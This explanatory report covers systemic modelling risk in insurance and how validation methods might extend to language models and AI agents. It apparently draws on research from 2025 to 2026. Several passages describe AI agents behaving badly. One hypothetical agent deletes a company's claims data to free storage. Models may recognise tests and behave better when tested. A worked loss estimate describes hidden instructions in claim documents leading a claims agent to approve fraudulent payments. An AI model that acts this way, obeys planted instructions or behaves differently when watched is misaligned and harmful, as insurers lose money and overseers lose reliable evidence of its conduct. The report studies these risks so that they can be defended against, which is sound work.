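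Systemic modelling risk is the danger that one modelling error strikes many firms at once. Concern about it grew after the 2008 financial crisis, when suspicion spread from banks' models to insurers', according to RMS (2014). The insurer Amlin and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied the problem together for three years and brought in a working party of 30 academics and practitioners, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015). The result was the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party's *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, which gives several reasons why insurers end up with the same models:

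- Building a catastrophe model is expensive, so a few vendors supply most of the market.
- Capital rules such as Solvency II require an insurer to use its approved model in important decisions, which leaves less room for alternatives.
- Consultants publish surveys of the assumptions firms make about extreme losses, and a modeller gains little by departing from them.

Different models can also share errors. Several vendors may fit their models to the same storms, or fill in a missing building type with the local average. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party cites a software engineering experiment in which independent teams wrote programs to the same specification and tended to make similar mistakes in the same places.

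*A simulation of the insurance industry* tests how much diversity helps. In *A simulation of the insurance industry* (2019), invented insurers and reinsurers cover catastrophes in four regions. There are up to four risk models, each of which underestimates the risk in one region and overestimates it in the other three. The researchers ran the industry 400 times with one shared model and 400 times each with two, three and four models, always with the same catastrophes. They then counted the events in which more than 10% of firms failed:

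| Capital and reinsurance | One shared model | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of twice the modelled extreme loss, with reinsurance | 4,212 | 1,561 |
| Capital of twice the modelled extreme loss, no reinsurance | 4,385 | 1,229 |
| Capital equal to the modelled extreme loss, with reinsurance | 22,486 | 10,323 |
| Capital equal to the modelled extreme loss, no reinsurance | 21,928 | 5,441 |

With capital equal to twice the modelled loss, moving from one model to four cut large failures by about 63%. The number of uninsured risks was about 50% higher with one model than with four. Doubling the capital reduced large failures even more, by 81%, from 22,486 to 4,212, with one shared model and reinsurance.

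These figures probably overstate the benefits of diversity. The simulated models are equally good and make their worst errors in different regions, whereas real models built from the same data share some of their errors. The researchers describe the simulated industry as entirely hypothetical. A real insurer that adopts an unusual model may end up with a worse one. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party therefore recommends diversity but does not consider it a complete solution. It also proposes an industry-wide stress test that assumes a major flaw in a major model, and asks supervisors to tolerate well-justified differences between firms' estimates.

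### Protections that need no accurate probability

An insurer can also limit the damage from a wrong probability without correcting it. It can add up the insured value in an area, or search for the mildest event that would bankrupt the company. Neither method requires a return period, and both show where the protections described next are most needed.

**Policy limits.** If the insurer caps each payment at $150,000, the most it can lose on its 20,000 houses falls from $6 billion to $3 billion, whichever model is right. But a family whose $300,000 house is destroyed has to find the other $150,000, and many families cannot. Limits also don't reduce how often claims occur, so a price that is too low for ordinary storms stays too low.

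An insurer can exclude a cause of loss from a policy only if it has thought of that cause. Before September 2001, US insurers neither priced terrorism nor excluded it from standard commercial policies, despite the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events*. Afterwards most of them refused to cover it, which protected them but left businesses without cover they had previously had. *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* partly attributes private insurers' failure to provide enough cover for floods, nuclear accidents and environmental pollution to ambiguity. Governments came to share the risk of floods and nuclear accidents.

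An insurer can use capital to pay claims from any cause, including those that no model contains, but holding it is expensive. At 5% a year, $1.5 billion costs the insurer $75 million, or $3,750 per house, which is more than the average model's expected claims. Holding the full $6 billion would cost $15,000 per house. The insurer can spread the cost by covering other perils in other places, but it may then take on risks that it understands less well. Bradley suggests weighing the benefit of diversifying against the added ambiguity.

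An insurer can pass part of its losses to a reinsurer that operates worldwide and therefore needs less capital for each risk. Bradley describes another possible gain. In his example, a cautious insurer that considers three models has to hold about $10 million, while a reinsurer that relies on one of them would hold $8 million. Moving the risk to the reinsurer saves the cost of holding the extra $2 million, which is $100,000 a year at 5%. But if the insurer's most pessimistic model is right, the reinsurer may not have enough money to pay. In the simulation with four models and the larger capital buffer, there were 1,561 large failures with reinsurance and 1,229 without it, because a failed reinsurer can bring down its clients. However, reinsurance let the simulated industry cover more customers in almost every case.

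A one-year policy limits how long an insurer is bound by a wrong price. If it prices for expected annual losses of $66.7 million and the true figure is $100 million, it loses $33.3 million in an average year, but it can raise the price or stop selling when the year ends. Penn Treaty, a long-term care insurer, sold policies that lasted for decades and could not get permission to raise its premiums in time. In an experiment by Cabantous and colleagues, insurers were less confident in their prices for 20-year policies than for one-year policies, even when both modelling firms agreed on the probability.

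With yearly repricing, customers may face a sudden price increase or lose their cover just after a disaster. Yearly repricing is also less useful for rare events than it seems, because years without a disaster give the insurer almost no evidence that its price is too low. After a hurricane, the insurer can reprice only if it had enough capital and reinsurance to survive the year.

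## Applying these methods to generative AI and AI agents

Insurance validation methods assume five conditions. The insurer has stated what the model is for, the version stays fixed until someone changes it, the outcome it predicts can be measured, a named person is accountable for the model, and its errors later appear in loss data. A motor pricing model meets all five conditions. A hurricane model meets the last one only after a storm, so insurers also rely on policy limits, capital and reinsurance.

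Language models, which generate text in response to written instructions, meet fewer of these conditions. The same is true of AI agents, which are language models with tools to look up records, change files or make payments. In the August 2026 presentation to state supervisors, Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best said generative AI poses a different governance problem from predictive models, not a harder version of the same one, according to NAIC minutes. Agents add a further problem because one error can trigger others before a person can intervene.

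Ingram reports in *AI Meets AW (Actuarial Wisdom)* that about 80% of the actuaries who answered a 2025 survey used AI, mostly for less than five hours a week. Insurers use agents much less. Imsirovic mostly sees early pilots and low-stakes roles, such as answering common questions, so the evidence on agents as underwriters comes largely from experiments.

### A stated use

Unlike a pricing model, one language model can summarize a medical report, answer a broker's question and draft a refusal letter, so an inventory needs an entry for each use. In Imsirovic's example, an agent that makes narrowly defined changes to policies may need less governance than the same type of agent paying claims. The risk grows with the importance of the decision, the system's autonomy, the difficulty of explaining its results, the speed at which it can change and the insurer's dependence on an outside firm. The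 NAIC's draft questionnaire for examiners asks how insurers assess autonomy and reversibility.

A language model can also stray from its stated use. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at the company Snorkel AI in which 13 language models from 2025 helped a simulated underwriter with 300 tasks, such as deciding whether a fictional insurer wanted a business as a customer. The insurer had its own rules and nine database tables. When the task was to recommend products, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, offered products outside the insurer's range 58% to 66% of the time. Other insurers commonly sell these products, so the models had apparently relied on general knowledge of the industry.

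Rules peculiar to one insurer caused a similar problem. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 solved nearly all the tasks with the least surprising answers but only 66% of those with the most surprising ones. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 92% and 88%, respectively, so stronger models may largely overcome this weakness. A validator can test for it with rules that differ from common practice.

### A fixed version

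A GLM gives the same price every time it is run on the same customer, but a language model often gives different answers to the same question. In an AI bulletin from the Society of Actuaries (2026), Jeff Heaton of the reinsurer RGA describes asking a model twice for the main underwriting concerns in an invented medical file. One summary mentioned that the applicant did not smoke, while the other left this out and added a family history of disease. A language model rated the similarity of the two summaries at 7 out of 10. When Heaton asked instead for a list of documented conditions in a fixed format, the score rose to 9 or 10. This test measures only consistency, so two answers that agree can both be wrong.

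A recent model can give opposite answers to the same question on the same day. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) gives an example from outside insurance, in which Claude Opus 5.5 judged five times whether the documents for a blood glucose meter met a testing requirement. The model answered once that they did, once that they did not, and three times that it could not determine the result. The example illustrates how to compare runs but does not show how often such conflicts occur.

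Dsouza and colleagues measured consistency by repeating their tasks up to four times with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of tasks a model got right every time was about 20% lower than the share it got right on a single try. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are random, it gets all four runs right on 0.9⁴, or 66%, of tasks. If it always fails the same tasks, the share stays at 90%. The measured drop suggests that some errors are random and others recur. Because of random errors, an insurer may accept one business and refuse an identical one, and a validator may be unable to reproduce the mistake.

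Vendors also update their models. An insurer can rerun a fixed set of applications after each update, but a small set will miss small changes. With 300 applications and 90% accuracy, the difference between two test runs has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. A drop from 90% to 88% would probably go unnoticed, yet it would mean 2,000 more errors a year for an insurer that processes 100,000 applications annually.

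An unchanged model can become more capable when it has a larger computing budget. Imsirovic cited UK AI Security Institute tests in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) improved models' performance on simulated multi-step cyberattacks by 59% without retraining. An insurer that gives an approved agent more time or wider permissions has therefore changed the risk and should review the whole deployment again.

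### A measurable outcome

Most underwriting experiments check the AI's decisions against a rulebook. For *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write a 143-page guidebook for an imaginary insurer of small businesses, then created 635 applications. In one, a shop leases 12,000 square feet and uses half for groceries. The guidebook allows at most 5,000 square feet of groceries, so the AI has to work out that the shop uses 6,000 and decline the application. Other applications leave out the deciding fact, and the AI should refer them to a person.

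One study compared a single language model, a model that first retrieves relevant passages from a guidebook, and a pipeline of three agents. One agent sorts the applications, another looks for missing facts, and the third checks rules that need several steps. The pipeline did best overall, with its largest gains on missing information and multi-step rules. Accuracy figures from such a test need a baseline. Here, 54% of the correct decisions were refusals, so a system that refused every application would be 54% accurate.

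An agent's agreement with a guidebook is evidence that it follows instructions, but not that the businesses it accepts will be profitable. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) acknowledges this about its own agent, which criticizes its decisions before a person sees them. The paper treats its accuracy figures as upper bounds because they come from curated cases, and it calls for long-term studies of whether greater accuracy improves profits. An insurer could run such a study by randomly assigning half of its eligible applications to the agent and the rest to underwriters, then comparing claims over several years.

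Fairness is easier to measure before claims arrive, but the results depend on what the auditor varies. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models. Some applications differed only in a name that suggested the applicant's race and sex. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant gap after correction for the number of tests. The audit measured an artificial disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, so it would have detected a large gap, but it was less reliable for small ones. A candidate's place in a list affected the ranking about as much as any demographic difference, so an insurer that asks a model to rank applications should shuffle them.

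*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) describes an audit of language models on real mortgage applications that varied the neighbourhood instead. The neighbourhood's racial make-up could influence decisions even when the application did not mention race. The models cited insufficient collateral more often when the application was for a minority neighbourhood, and sometimes gave only "Other" as the reason, which an applicant cannot contest. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably help. The two audits used different models and tasks, but their findings are compatible, because a test that changes only the name would miss a proxy effect of neighbourhood.

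### A named owner

The person an insurer's inventory names as a system's owner has to be able to find out why the system acted and to stop it. In the pipeline that Richardson and colleagues tested, a wrong acceptance could start with the agent that sorted the application, the one that searched for missing facts or the one that checked the rules, so the owner needs a log of every step. Richardson and colleagues warn that each added agent makes a system harder to audit, though the pipeline was also the most accurate design in their test.

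Vendors complicate ownership further. Imsirovic suggests asking whether the insurer understands how the system behaves and can test and halt it, and how hard it would be to replace. If many insurers depend on one vendor's language model, a faulty update can affect them all at once, which is a form of systemic modelling risk.

In a later bulletin from the Society of Actuaries (2026), Dale Hall, who directs the society's research institute, discusses a March 2026 report by NIST, the US standards agency, on monitoring AI. The report leaves open who should monitor a deployed system, what they should monitor and how often. It also extends monitoring beyond accuracy to areas such as security, legal compliance and how people use the system.

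The Society of Actuaries and MIT FutureTech, a research group, released the first report of their Foresight Project, on AI and the future of the actuarial profession, on 1 December 2026 (Society of Actuaries, 2026). Rosanes (2026) reports in *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates* that governance frameworks built for deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input, are straining under generative AI. The research is exploratory, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how many insurers have it.

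### Losses that come back as data

Hall notes that live AI systems often lack reliable records of the right answer, so an insurer may never learn that an agent made a mistake. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 claims a year that average $5,000, and overpays 2% of them by $500. The overpayments cost $1 million a year but raise total claims by only 0.2%, which is far too little to show up in actual-to-expected ratios, and few overpaid customers will complain.

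The insurer can create the missing data by having people re-examine a random sample of claims without seeing the agent's decision. Among 1,000 claims, they would expect to find about 20 overpayments. The same method works for underpaid and refused claims if the sample includes them.

Sampling cannot help with a single irreversible error, because an insurer cannot wait for such losses to accumulate before estimating their frequency. At the August meeting, Nevada's Gennady Stolyarov contrasted a chatbot giving a customer wrong information, which staff can correct, with an agent deleting the company's claims data to free storage space. Connecticut's proposal that insurers be able to halt unauthorized AI actions addresses this kind of failure only if someone notices the action in time.

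Agents are gaining ways to cause direct losses. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the Bank of England, reviewed more than 177,000 tools that developers had built for agents. Over 16 months, the share of usage from tools that change outside systems rose from about a quarter to 65%, according to Imsirovic. The number of servers through which agents can make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

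### Estimating AI risk with scenario chains

Some insurers are interested in covering other companies' losses from AI agents, and they would need to price this cover without much claims data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) offers a blueprint for an AI insurance market. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and several co-authors work for the insurer QBE, so some of them have a commercial interest in such a market.

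One way to estimate the risk is to copy the structure of a catastrophe model. The modeller breaks a scenario into steps, obtains a probability for each from tests or experts, and multiplies them:

expected yearly loss = attempts × P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × average loss

Suppose criminals hide instructions to approve a payment in the documents they send to an AI claims agent. The figures below are invented. The low column halves each of the three probabilities, and the high column doubles each of them.

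| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| The agent follows the hidden instruction | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| The payment passes a separate check | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| The insurer cannot recover the money | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Average loss | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $50,000 | $400,000 | $3.2 million |

Doubling or halving all three probabilities produces a 64-fold range. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, they will partly cancel, and a more typical range is about $120,000 to $1.3 million. But experts who have read the same few incident reports may all err in the same direction.

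The method for combining the experts' answers also affects the price. If one expert puts a probability at 1% and another at 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 3.2%. Using the ordinary average gives a price about 70% higher.

A shared weakness can make the chain misleading. If the separate check uses the same language model as the claims agent, the same instruction may defeat both. In the worst case, every payment the agent approves passes the check, and the central estimate rises fivefold to $2 million. The chain also omits any scenario that nobody thought of, just as insurers' models omitted the Thai floods.

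Even so, a scenario chain can be useful to an insurer that distrusts the total, because it shows which step a control would affect and the insurer can test some of the steps. If the insurer attacks its own agent 1,000 times and succeeds 50 times, the standard error of the 5% estimate is only 0.7 percentage points. But the estimate covers only the attacks the insurer tried. Criminals will look for others and repeat whichever ones work, so the success rate can rise as soon as the insurer starts using the agent.

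### Systems that can recognize a test

A language model may be able to detect that it is being tested, whereas a GLM gives a tester the same price as a customer. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what a request was for, the models identified the obvious bias audits as fairness tests 89% of the time, and every time when given a list of possible answers. By contrast, nothing suggests that the pricing systems in the Italian audit of motor prices could recognize invented drivers.

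A model may recognize a test without behaving differently in it. The models gave equal ratings to applications that differed only in race and to applications that differed only in a hobby, so the experiment could not show whether the equal ratings came from recognizing the test or from the applications' identical content. How often models identify a test also depends on how researchers ask. When researchers disguised the audits by mixing applicants of different quality, the models volunteered that they were fairness tests only 2% of the time. When given a list of answers, the models chose that explanation for 70% of the disguised audits, but also for 74% of comparisons that contained no racial difference, so the list itself probably suggested the answer.

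If an agent might recognize tests and behave better in them, a clean test result is weaker evidence of how it behaves in use. When an agent makes no serious error in n independent tests, a validator can be 95% confident that its serious error rate is below about 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 tests. But if the agent recognizes 89% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 1,100 tests provide evidence about its normal behaviour, and the limit rises to 0.27%. If it recognizes only 2% of them, the limit barely changes. Validators therefore have good reason to disguise tests, for example by mixing them into live work, and to compare the agent's behaviour in known tests with its behaviour in use.

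### How much of the insurance approach transfers

Hall argues that actuarial validation extends naturally to AI monitoring, because actuaries already check whether experience departs from expectations and revise their models. OSFI similarly applies the same principles to every algorithm. Imsirovic suggests layered controls, in which an insurer keeps the independent validation it uses for predictive models, adds records of prompts for generative AI, and requires stricter approval when an agent can change cover or issue payments.

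Staged approval suits AI agents particularly well because it limits losses even when the error rate is unknown. An agent limited to 500 claims a week and $1,000 per claim can pay out at most $500,000 a week. The insurer can raise these limits as people re-examine the agent's decisions and gather evidence about its error rate. Finding no serious errors in about 300 randomly chosen claims supports a serious error rate below 1%, and finding none in 3,000 supports a rate below 0.1%.

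The opposing argument is that these procedures can create false assurance when nobody observes the outcomes. Claims eventually reveal a mistake in reviewing a motor tariff, but if reviewers approve an agent that would delete records once in a million tasks, their decision will look correct for a long time. Managers may then give the agent more freedom because its approvals have accumulated. The Federal Reserve excluded generative and agentic AI from its model guidance, which is consistent with this worry, although it gave a different reason.

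Review can be worthwhile even when outcomes are infrequent. Florida's experts, for example, can still find faulty code and implausible assumptions in hurricane models. But insurers do not rely on that review alone to survive a hurricane, and an agent's makers and users can change its behaviour much faster than the climate changes the frequency of storms. There is therefore a strong case for applying these methods to frequent, reversible decisions that people can re-examine, such as payments on small claims. For rare and irreversible actions, a clean validation report is weak evidence, and an insurer gains more by not allowing the agent to take them or by requiring a person to approve each one.
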